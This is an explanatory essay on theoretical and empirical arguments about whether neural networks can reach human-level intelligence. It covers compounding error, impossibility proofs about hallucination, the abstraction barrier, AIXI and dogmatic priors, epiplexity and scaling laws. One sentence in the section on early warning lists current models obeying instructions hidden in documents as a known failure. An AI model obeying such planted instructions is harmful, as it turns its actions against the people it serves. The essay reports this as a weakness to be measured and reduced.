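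LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start a company. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as a large language model gets from text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text leaves out most of what a child knows about the physical world. He proposes instead a network trained on video to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, because most of the fine detail is unpredictable. An agent could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. All of this would be trained by gradient descent, so he objects to language models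 and not to deep learning.

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, when they should learn what will happen. He argued that they have no goal in the outside world and get no feedback in ordinary use on whether an answer was right. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with David Silver, proposes agents that learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions. Such agents can use neural networks, though Sutton thinks standard training methods handle continual learning badly. Bui goes further than any of the three in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), ruling out all current neural network approaches at any scale, but he offers a conceptual critique rather than a theorem.

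Genewein and colleagues, who are among the optimists, agree that scaling up pretraining alone will not produce human-level AI. They also report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods combined, including reinforcement learning and tools, are still insufficient. They expect developers to add the missing parts step by step, whereas LeCun and Sutton expect developers to start again from a different kind of training. Either way, a successful system could still be a large neural network, so these positions imply problems for particular products and training methods more clearly than they imply a barrier in principle.

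### A small error at every step

LeCun has also offered a short mathematical argument against any system that produces its answer one piece at a time. Suppose each step has a probability $e$ of an error that ruins the result, and that the steps are independent. The probability of getting through $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success})=(1-e)^n$$

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 500 steps without an error is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% helps, but the chance is again about 0.7% at 5,000 steps.

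The formula assumes that errors are never repaired and are equally likely on every task. In the table, the average error rate stays at 1% per step while one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and final | 0.7% |
| A check catches 95% of errors, and the system redoes the step | 78% |
| All errors fall on one task in ten, where the rate is 10% per step | 90% |

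Programming resembles the second row, because tests reveal many mistakes in time to fix them. The third row describes a model that reliably solves familiar problems but cannot solve a few others. Many errors are also harmless, since there are many acceptable ways to write a proof or an essay.

Dependence between steps can also increase errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more mistakes when their input already contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models showed the effect too, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

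Measurements on real tasks show the net result of these effects. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* and later updates, the estimate is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

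The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2025 that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work fits METR's earlier data fairly well, so the compounding formula is a reasonable description of any one model. But the failure rate has fallen from model to model. If the rate is constant within each model, GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes implies an 18% chance of failure per minute, and a horizon of 12 hours implies about 0.1%. Compounding error would be a barrier only if something stopped this rate from falling further, and nothing in the formula implies that this will happen.

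The formula does explain why a model with a long measured horizon can still be unreliable. If a model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and its chance of failure is constant throughout each task, it reaches 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a slowdown beyond that length could go unnoticed for a while. Models may also do worse on work without automatic scoring than on METR's tasks, because such work offers fewer chances to catch a mistake.

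### Proofs that every model must fail

Measured trends can stop, so some critics look for a proof instead. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an early one in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal rule for learning from evidence. He used the contrarian construction described earlier, which defeats any computable predictor.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to argue that hallucinations, or false answers, are inevitable. It lists all the models as $h_0,h_1,h_2,\ldots$ and all the questions as $s_0,s_1,s_2,\ldots$, and defines the true answer to question $s_i$ as something other than what $h_i$ says, so every model is wrong at least once. However, a program outside the list can compute these "true" answers and so get every question right. Even within the list, the models need not all fail on the same question,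 since $h_5$ may correctly answer the one that $h_4$ gets wrong.

They also claim that each model fails infinitely often, but their proof contains a slip. It makes the model numbered $k \bmod (k+1)$ wrong on question $k$, but that number is always $k$, so the proof guarantees only one failure per model. An order that keeps returning to every model (0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2 and so on) would fix the proof.

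Their most interesting proof uses questions whose answers do not depend on any list of models. It asks whether a given program will eventually stop, which Turing showed that no general method can decide. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to every such question and is wrong about only seven programs. Someone could then write a new program as follows:

1. Store the seven programs in a table with their correct answers.
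2. When a question concerns one of the seven, give the stored answer.
3. Otherwise, give the model's answer.

This program would always be right, which contradicts Turing's theorem. The same reasoning works for any finite number of errors, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

The proof applies to every computable method, not just neural networks. That includes any future AI design, and it includes people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. John Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued that human reasoning goes beyond computation. If they were right, the theorem might not apply to people, but people show no sign of being able to answer such questions in general. For example, a short program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Whether it would ever stop depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians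 have been trying to settle since 1742.

The proof also assumes that the model can't say "I don't know". A cautious system could run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops, answer "no" if it finds a valid proof that it never will, and otherwise decline to answer. It would leave infinitely many questions open but never give a false answer. The theorem therefore makes ignorance unavoidable, not error, and there are many questions people can't answer either.

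Mohsin and colleagues also show that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and that learning one doesn't help it learn the next. A person can't memorise every telephone number either, but people and models can both look one up. Their claims about how transformers lose track of long inputs are more relevant to the comparison with people, because this fault depends on the transformer's design. A different design might therefore remove it, and they suggest several changes.

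A useful impossibility result would have to rule out good approximations as well as exact solutions. Genewein and colleagues say that theorists know much less about the limits of approximation than about those of exact solutions, and that existing negative results may therefore be a poor guide to practical performance. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) comes closer to a limit specific to networks. It argues that standard feed-forward networks, which pass their input through the layers once, can capture only trivial abstract concepts, whatever their size or training data. But it also concludes that finite networks can represent physical objects, and that learning physical concepts requires control over what data to collect next.

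### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues are optimists, but the possible bottlenecks listed in their report include a similar worry, an "abstraction barrier" proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner. Systems trained mainly on human writing inherit human concepts such as force and cause. They may recombine these concepts quickly and well but be unable to form new ones from raw observations.

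The report illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but with the science restricted to what people knew before Newton. According to the report, it is highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

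Most people would probably agree, but the comparison is unfair to the model. No scholar of 1650 could have reached general relativity from a library either, because it took many people more than two centuries of work with telescopes, clocks and laboratories. A fair test would give the AI time and instruments, and the report says that interactive learning may be needed to overcome the barrier. It also says the barrier might keep a single AI at roughly human level while large groups of such AIs went further. A barrier at that level would matter for superintelligence, but it wouldn't stop AI from matching skilled people.

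Lerchner's reason for expecting the barrier is philosophical. His paper *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that a physical process counts as computation only when someone divides its continuous states into symbols, and that this requires a conscious observer. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he does not speak for his employer. The paper is about consciousness, and even a reader who accepts its conclusion would need a further argument to show that there is a barrier to discovery. If a machine produced a new formula that correctly predicted a comet's motion, the prediction would be just as good whether or not the machine experienced anything.

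In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. He distinguishes deduction from known rules, induction from many examples, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling. Language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, but he thinks they can't invent a cause that no existing text describes. His case study is general relativity. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his argument that a learner that corrects its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct, because Newton's theory fitted the data extremely well. The exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet. Einstein started instead by imagining a person in free fall who feels no weight. Zahavy concedes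 that a language model could probably derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

This account leaves out errors that appear as contradictions between theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but in Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light. A system could detect this contradiction without any new data. That would give it a reason to look for a repair, though it would not show how to make one.

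It is also unclear what makes a concept new. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes abstraction as turning a recurring structure into a reusable building block, which can make new thoughts possible. Yet people can usually define such blocks in older terms. The derivative in calculus, for example, is the limit of a ratio, and a program can compute it with ordinary arithmetic. A system that can run any program can therefore express the concept, but it may lack a way to find that definition among countless useless ones and recognise its value. The barrier is then a problem of search and feedback, which better methods could solve.

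AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how researchers extracted concepts from it that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. So a neural network can form useful concepts that people lack. But chess provides exact rules and a clear result for every game, which raw observations of nature do not.

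### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have begun to build models for experiments like the pre-Newtonian one. Asking a modern model to forget later knowledge does not work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that, depending on the model, up to a fifth of responses contained disclaimers, such as that something was not yet known in 1914. The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old documents.

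*Introducing talkie* presents one of the largest such models, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion text fragments from before 1931. Later knowledge can get into even this model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that talkie's developers avoided using modern AI to read scanned pages, because it can insert present-day facts into old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Descriptions of events should be harder for a model to predict if the events happened after its training cutoff, and for the historical models the difficulty does start to rise around that date.

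GPT-1900 is the nearest thing to the thought experiment. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer trained it on 22 billion fragments of text from before 1900 and then on physics texts. The developer then used reinforcement learning to train it to work out why nineteenth-century physics could not explain observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's own test, and a later version did better.

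That falls short of an independent discovery, because someone who already knew the answer chose the observations and told the model that they were a problem. The training rewards may also have contained hints. A failure would prove little either, because the model was trained on far less text than today's leading models. No one can run the thought experiment as stated, because writers before Newton left far too little text.

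Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a harder test of whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Willison found it among the research questions of talkie's developers. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version in which an AI tries to rediscover known breakthroughs. The AI can ask for experiments, and the examiners refuse any that could not have been done at the time. That would meet part of the objection about libraries. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports another objection, from Elon Musk, that the test measures superintelligence because Einstein was so exceptional. Passing would be strong evidence against the barrier, but a model could fail and still match nearly every working scientist.

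### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Research mathematics is a better-documented test of originality, because the answers were not in any training text. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an external force. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* counts this as the solution of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It adds that OpenAI later published answers to more than 300 open questions in one day. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved nine problems posed by Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years.

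These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat what they have read. They are also evidence against the claim that compounding errors are a barrier in practice. The DeepMind system used Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof, so it could find a mistake before building on it.

The solved problems are weaker evidence about whether AI can form new concepts, because people had posed the problems, defined the terms and decided what would count as an answer. An essay quoted by NewsNowGR compares the systems to someone who finds a needle after others have built the haystack and pointed out where to look. A proof can still introduce an idea that is useful elsewhere, as many human proofs have. Better evidence would be mathematicians adopting definitions that an AI introduced, but that takes longer to appear than a count of solved problems.

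Physics shows the same division between solving well-defined problems and doing research. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Yale researchers and colleagues examined 250 supposedly wrong answers models gave in physics tests, and found that only 12 contained an actual physics error. John Sous, one of the researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says it is "not clear yet" whether it can do research from beginning to end. The physicist Suvrat Raju, quoted in Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, thinks current models lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth studying.

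A new physical theory also has to be tested against observation. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that general relativity explained Mercury's drift without being adjusted to fit, but physicists still wanted a new prediction, which they tested during the 1919 eclipse. Human theorists face the same requirement, so it slows AI but is not a limit specific to AI. Some laboratories already let models take part in the testing. The News International reports that at Yale, Anthropic's Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom, collects the data, and can do a week's worth of human work in a night. The model gets observations that no person has yet put into words, though people built the apparatus and chose what to study.

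## The view that the ideal agent is the wrong measure

The optimists and the researchers who prove impossibility results both compare real systems with an ideal. Several philosophers and computer scientists think this is a mistake. They object that Solomonoff induction depends on an arbitrary choice of computer and assumes unlimited computation, and that AIXI acts on the world from outside it. If these faults are serious, we learn little about an AI system from how far it falls short of AIXI.

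### The choice of universal computer

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses the example of a string that begins with ten 0s. In Python, a two-line loop prints 0s forever, but printing ten 0s and then 1s takes a longer program. A predictor based on Python therefore gives another 0 a higher probability than a 1. But someone could design a language in which "ten 0s, then 1s" is a basic instruction and "0s forever" requires a longer program.

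Suppose this odd language needs 2 bits for the switching string and 12 bits for the constant one. Both programs still fit after ten 0s, and the prior favours the switch by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, so the predictor is almost certain that a 1 comes next. The definition of the ideal allows such a language. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that a suitable choice of computer can make any string arbitrarily simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects appeals to Occam's razor altogether, partly because "simplicity" is vague. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a computer, but the choice of computer remains open.

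The usual reply is that a bad choice adds only a limited loss. If the eleventh symbol is a 0, the predictor loses about 10 bits on it, drops the switching program and expects 0s from then on. More generally, any universal computer can run another's programs once it has a translator. A translator of $c$ bits adds at most about $c$ bits to the complexity of any string, and hence to the bound on total log loss. A few thousand bits make no noticeable difference over a trillion fragments of text, but they can determine the result on a task with 20 examples. The objection is therefore weak against comparisons over a whole training run, and much stronger against claims about how few examples the ideal would need.

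Similar totals also don't guarantee similar predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that for any two versions of the ideal, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Their totals can still be similar because each version's better predictions on some symbols can keep offsetting its worse predictions on others. If a computable source generates the data, the predictions of both versions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

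Neth's main argument is that two defences of the ideal agent conflict when applied to learners that people could build. Defenders answer the objection that the ideal is arbitrary by saying that all versions of it converge, and the objection that it is uncomputable by saying that computable approximations exist. But Neth argues that the approximations do not always converge. Each has to neglect some computable sources, and two that neglect different ones can disagree forever. Sterkenburg finds the same conflict in Putnam's argument against computable predictors. He also doubts that the ideal justifies Occam's razor or gives machine learning a useful goal.

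These arguments are objections to using the ideal as a foundation for all inductive reasoning. They are weaker objections to using it as a measure, since two approximations of it may disagree about a contrived source and still agree closely about English text, though that agreement would need to be tested.

### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

For an agent, a bad choice of computer can do much more harm. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this by constructing what they call a dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent faces two levers. Lever A pays 0.1 points in every round and lever B pays 1, but the agent doesn't know this. The construction works as follows:

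1. Choose any computable rule of behaviour, here "always pull A".
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves just like the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it.
3. Combine the two into a new prior, $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$, with a small number such as 0.01 for $\varepsilon$.

The new prior still gives some weight to every environment, so it counts as universal. As long as the agent pulls A, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their relative weights, which stay at 100 to 1. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, pulling B is worth at most

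$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\approx 0.0099$$

Once the agent has learned A's reward, continuing to pull A is worth about 0.1, so the agent never tries B. It would consider B only if it expected about 0.01 or less from A.

The rigged computer is almost as good a predictor as the original. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it can run the original's programs after reading a translator of only 7 bits. But while the next symbol reveals a predictor's mistake, an agent that avoids lever B because it expects harm never gets evidence that B is safe.

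Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic AIXI, rewarded for correctly guessing a string of 0s and 1s, may get only a third of them right, which is worse than flipping a coin. Its Legg-Hutter score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. With another choice of computer, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a version of the result that also covers classes of environments without the universal mixture, by pairing each environment with a matching one that punishes the agent.

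An obvious reply is that nobody would choose a computer with "always pull A" built in. Leike and Hutter agree that such computers are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random between universal computers, where a move is more likely if the translator between the two computers is shorter. He hoped that the long-run frequency of visits to each computer would show which ones are natural, but no stable frequencies exist.

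Another remedy is to change the agent, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does by adding periods of deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent. Its average performance approaches the best available regardless of which computer defines its prior. A serious drawback is that it must sometimes take actions that it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous. "Best available" can also be a poor standard, since an agent that falls into an inescapable trap may quickly learn to do as well as anyone can there.

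The construction therefore undermines the claim that AIXI is the best agent in any absolute sense. It doesn't show that trained networks explore badly, since developers can add exploration during training.

### Simplicity relative to what a learner knows

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative, and try to define it by how easily a particular learner can obtain a method, given everything the learner already has. They call the learner's computer, together with its stored information, an "information vantage point".

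Their example is the text of *Hamlet*, which one can specify by writing out the whole play, by giving a compressed file to a reader who can unpack it, or by giving a short download command to a reader with internet access. A reader who has memorised the play needs only the title. Similarly, a learner that has Python in its files can use any Python program by specifying only the program and a pointer to Python. It hardly matters whether the underlying computer was designed with Python in mind.

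This also helps with the function from the first section, which sent 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The rule "return the input" fits these observations, but so does

$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

which sends 0 to 9. One could invent a language in which this formula is the shorter of the two. But from our vantage point, we can specify "return the input" without having seen the data, whereas the formula needs the three observed numbers written into it.

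The justification is that no method available to the learner predicts much better, by the regret theorem described earlier. This justification doesn't require the world to be simple. It works well for prediction, although it gives up on a single ideal for all learners, because a network trained on the web and a child have different vantage points and so different standards. It is incomplete for action, because the theorem limits log loss on what the learner observes, and the dogmatic agent predicts its own observations well. Records of other people pulling lever B might reassure the agent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

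### A million bits that nobody can predict

The assumption of unlimited computation causes a different problem. A secure pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose such a program takes 2,000 bits to write down and turns a 128-bit key into a million bits.

The string is easy for the ideal because the generator and the key together form a program of about 2,130 bits, so the ideal loses at most about that much in total. The fair-coin hypothesis starts with far more weight but loses half of it with each symbol. After roughly 2,130 symbols the correct program overtakes it, and the ideal predicts nearly everything that follows.

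A feasible learner loses about a million bits. Even one that knows the generator would have to find the key among $2^{128}$ possibilities. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

The shortfall is therefore almost a million bits, and no feasible amount of computation removes it. It is also harmless, since skilled people can't predict the string either, and secure communication depends on that. (Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography assumes they do.) So the number of bits by which a network falls short of the ideal doesn't measure how much the shortfall matters.

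One response is to penalise slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior for this purpose in 2002. In one later version, the probability of a string $x$ is

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the time that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, this one is computable.

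The speed prior doesn't solve the problem of the million bits, however. The program that contains the correct key is fast as well as short. If it runs for a billion steps, the penalty is only 30 bits, so a predictor that used the speed prior would lose at most about 2,160 bits. The prior counts only the time needed to run the right program, not to find it. Filan, Leike and Hutter proved in 2016 that their version of the prior can't be computed in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation.

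Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, avoid this by asking what a bounded observer could predict before anyone has chosen the key. For a random source of data $X$, they consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities within a time limit $T$, and select the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]$$

The length of the winning program, $|P|$, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. Because the expectation covers every possible key, storing one key in the program almost never helps.

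| Measure | Value for the million bits |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | at most about 2,130 bits |
| Levin complexity (program length plus the logarithm of running time) | at most about 2,160 bits |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Epiplexity | a small constant |

The last two rows follow from a theorem of Finzi and colleagues, which, strictly speaking, is about families of generators whose keys can grow. Both rows match the common-sense view that the string contains a lot of noise and nothing to learn.

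These measures also count information that a learner gains by computation. The rules of chess and the AlphaZero training procedure fit into a short program, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains hardly any information beyond them. An ideal agent would not need to practise, because it could work out the consequences of the rules at once. For a bounded learner, those consequences are most of what there is to know about chess. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create this kind of information, which is why a model can benefit from data that another program generated.

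Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Roughly, they measure how far and for how long a network's loss falls during training. In one experiment they used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change in steps according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. They soon predicted rule 15 perfectly, improved slowly throughout training on rule 54, and made no progress on rule 30. Finzi and colleagues therefore classify rule 30's output as random for a bounded observer.

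But an ordinary program can compute the answer for rule 30 with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, in a fraction of a second on a laptop. There are only 256 rules of this type, so a program could also discover the right one by trying them all on the examples. The output is therefore almost completely predictable under the formal definition, with any reasonable time limit. The estimate reflects what these networks failed to learn, even though a program within the time limit would have learned it. Bounded measures can thus separate harmless shortfalls from avoidable ones only if the estimate includes programs other than networks, because otherwise a weakness shared by all networks looks like noise in the data.

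### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI's formula places the agent's calculations outside the world it acts on. If AIXI controlled a robot that could open its casing and remove a memory board, it would plan as if it could still plan perfectly afterwards, whatever the board did. AIXI might learn from watching other robots that removing boards ends the supply of rewards. But it couldn't represent the reason, that the board carries out the calculations, and it couldn't learn by removing its own board because it wouldn't survive.

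Theorists call this the problem of embedded agency, and it also affects dealings with other agents. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so no hypothesis it has exactly describes a world containing another AIXI. If two AIXIs negotiate, neither is guaranteed to get better at predicting the other. People deal with their equals all the time, so a theory of intelligence that leaves this out is missing something important.

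The objection counts more against AIXI as a measure than against present AI systems. A language model runs on hardware in the world, and its training text describes computers, memory boards and language models. It may reason badly about its own situation, but nothing in its design prevents it from thinking about it. Differing from AIXI in this respect could be an improvement.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the theory to cover embedded agents. Their agent uses a single model to predict both its observations and its own actions, so it treats itself as part of the universe it is uncertain about. This lets it reason about others who run similar algorithms. Take a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. An agent that treats the other player's move as independent of its own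 always does better by defecting. Now suppose that it believes the other player will make the same choice as itself with probability $q$. Then

$$\text{cooperate: } 3q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } q+5(1-q)$$

Cooperation has the higher expected score when $q$ exceeds 5/7. At $q=0.9$, the expected score is 2.7 for cooperation and 1.4 for defection. Meulemans and colleagues show that embedded agents can reach forms of cooperation that separate agents can't.

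This reasoning takes one's own choice as evidence, which was the mistake in the game with two doors, because the network's choice carried none of the expert's knowledge. But two copies of one program do tend to choose alike, so here one player's choice is evidence of the other's. Many decision theorists would still defect, on the grounds that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to cooperate.

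Meulemans and colleagues also define a universal version that starts from Solomonoff's prior. Its agents can form consistent predictions of each other, including predictions about predictions without limit. This resolves much of the theoretical objection, but the ideal is no closer to real machines, because this consistency again depends on the reflective oracle, which nobody can build.

### What the ideal is still good for

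Genewein and colleagues place universal AI at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. As an upper limit on prediction, it survives most of these objections. If physics gives no clue which of two identical radioactive atoms will decay first, even unlimited computation can't do better than even odds. A forecast that future AI will do better is therefore wrong, or assumes information that we don't have. But a large gap between a system and the limit doesn't show that a better system is feasible. As with the pseudorandom string, the system may already be doing as well as any feasible system could.

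Researchers can also use the outputs of random programs to test models, not only to train them. They know which program produced each string, so they know what a perfect prediction would be, and a freshly drawn program is unlikely to have appeared in the training text. However, a test can be unfair even when the program is short and fast, as the pseudorandom generator is. Failure on a task reveals an avoidable weakness only if some method can solve it from the same examples with a practical amount of computation, as trying all 256 rules does for the cellular automaton.

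## Two views on whether shortcomings would show in time

A fair test can reveal a weakness in today's networks, but it is less clear whether such tests would reveal a barrier to advanced AI before that barrier stopped progress. A long run of good results is evidence that no barrier is close if barriers show early, but much weaker evidence if they can stay hidden.

### The case for early warning

Researchers can find some weaknesses without building a large network. Marcus could explain from the design of his copying network why it failed on odd numbers, and a tiny network was enough to demonstrate the failure. A limit that comes from a network's design, such as its fixed number of layers, should also appear in a small version if researchers make the task long enough. They can train networks of several sizes and see how the task length at which the networks fail changes with size. More computation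 will help a lot if doubling the network's size doubles the length of task it can handle, but not if each doubling adds only one step.

Commercial use exposes other failures, because a mistake that matters at work costs somebody money. Genewein and colleagues list several problems already seen in current systems, including false answers, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and poor judgement about what the model doesn't know. Newer models do somewhat better on all of these, though Genewein and colleagues can't say whether the improvement will continue.

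A ceiling should also slow progress before stopping it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves about 1.5 times, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. They multiply these to get annual growth in "effective compute" of about 11 times, which they round down to ten. Suppose a skill has so far improved by the same amount with each tenfold increase. If the next increase brings half the usual gain and the one after it a quarter, researchers will have had about two years of warning. This kind of slowing has already appeared when today's models are given more computation while they work on an answer. The extra computation helps, but Genewein and colleagues say that the gains level off fairly quickly.

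Sudden jumps in ability would weaken this argument, but some of them may come from how researchers measure success. If a problem takes 100 steps and only a perfect solution counts, raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate from 0.6% to 37%. Researchers who track the accuracy of each step would see both progress and any slowdown much sooner.

Theory is a less reliable guide to where networks will fail. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, gave an example in an interview with Will Petillo. Training a network to imitate another network is sometimes provably infeasible, yet networks learn many real problems. Presumably the real problems have some property that makes them easier, but nobody has described it mathematically. Researchers therefore often can't work out in advance whether a new problem will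 be easy.

### Why nobody can certify that the gap is small

Suppose a network loses a total of 1,000,000 bits predicting a long file, and someone then writes a 900,000-bit program that prints the file. The ideal predictor would lose at most 900,000 bits, because it averages over that program among others. The network therefore falls short of the ideal by at least 100,000 bits, and anyone can check this by running the program.

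Nobody can give a similar demonstration that the network is close to the ideal. It would require a proof that no much shorter program prints the file. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, showed that such proofs don't exist for high complexities. His argument runs as follows:

1. Choose some axioms for mathematics, and write a program that goes through all possible proofs from them in order.
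2. Have it stop when it finds a proof that some particular string has a complexity above 10,000 bits, and print that string.
3. Suppose the whole program, including the axioms, is 5,000 bits long. If it ever stops, it will have printed, with 5,000 bits, a string that supposedly needs more than 10,000.

This is a contradiction, so if the axioms prove only true statements, the search never ends. Those axioms therefore can't prove that any string has a complexity above 10,000 bits. Yet almost every string of 20,000 bits has a complexity that high, since there are $2^{20,000}$ such strings and fewer than $2^{10,001}$ programs of 10,000 bits or less. The figure of 5,000 bits is only an illustration. In general, the search program needs a fixed number of bits plus roughly $\log_2 L$ bits to state the limit $L$, so it is shorter than $L$ bits when $L$ is large enough. Stronger axioms raise the limit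 but don't remove it.

The theorem weakens the case for early warning less than it may seem to, because it rules out only a certificate, and other evidence can still be good. It also doesn't apply to data that researchers generate from a known source, and it compares networks with a predictor that has unlimited computation. If the comparison is limited to programs that finish within a fixed time, a search could in principle settle the matter, although it would have to try about $2^{1,000}$ programs just to cover those of 1,000 bits. For advanced AI, the more relevant comparison is with people. A single task that people can do and models can't is enough to show a shortfall, but success on every task tried so far doesn't rule out a shortfall on untried ones.

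Genewein and colleagues raise a related difficulty about approximations. Andrey Kolmogorov studied how well the best program can describe some data as the program's allowed length increases, say from 500 bits to 600. This relationship, now called the structure function, cannot in general be known without running the programs, and it need not be smooth. For the digits of π, a program slightly too short to contain a method for calculating them may do no better than guessing, while a slightly longer one gets every digit right. A long period without progress can therefore end abruptly, and steady progress can stop for no visible reason.

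### What a flattening loss curve leaves open

Developers predict the loss of a large model by fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to smaller ones. A simple version is

$$L(C)=E+kC^{-a}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, and $k$ and $a$ are positive numbers chosen to fit the results. As $C$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches the constant $E$. This constant is the sum $E=H+U$, where $H$ is the true randomness of text, which no predictor could remove, and $U$ is the loss due to structure that the networks haven't begun to learn. The fit gives only the sum, so we can't conclude from it that $E$ is all randomness.

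The table shows two imaginary cases with $k=1$ and $a=0.15$. In the first, 1.7 bits per text fragment are truly random. In the second, only 1.5 bits are random, and networks start to learn the remaining 0.2 bits of structure once computation has grown ten-million-fold.

| Computation | Loss if 1.7 bits are random | Loss if 1.5 bits are random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
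| 10,000 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
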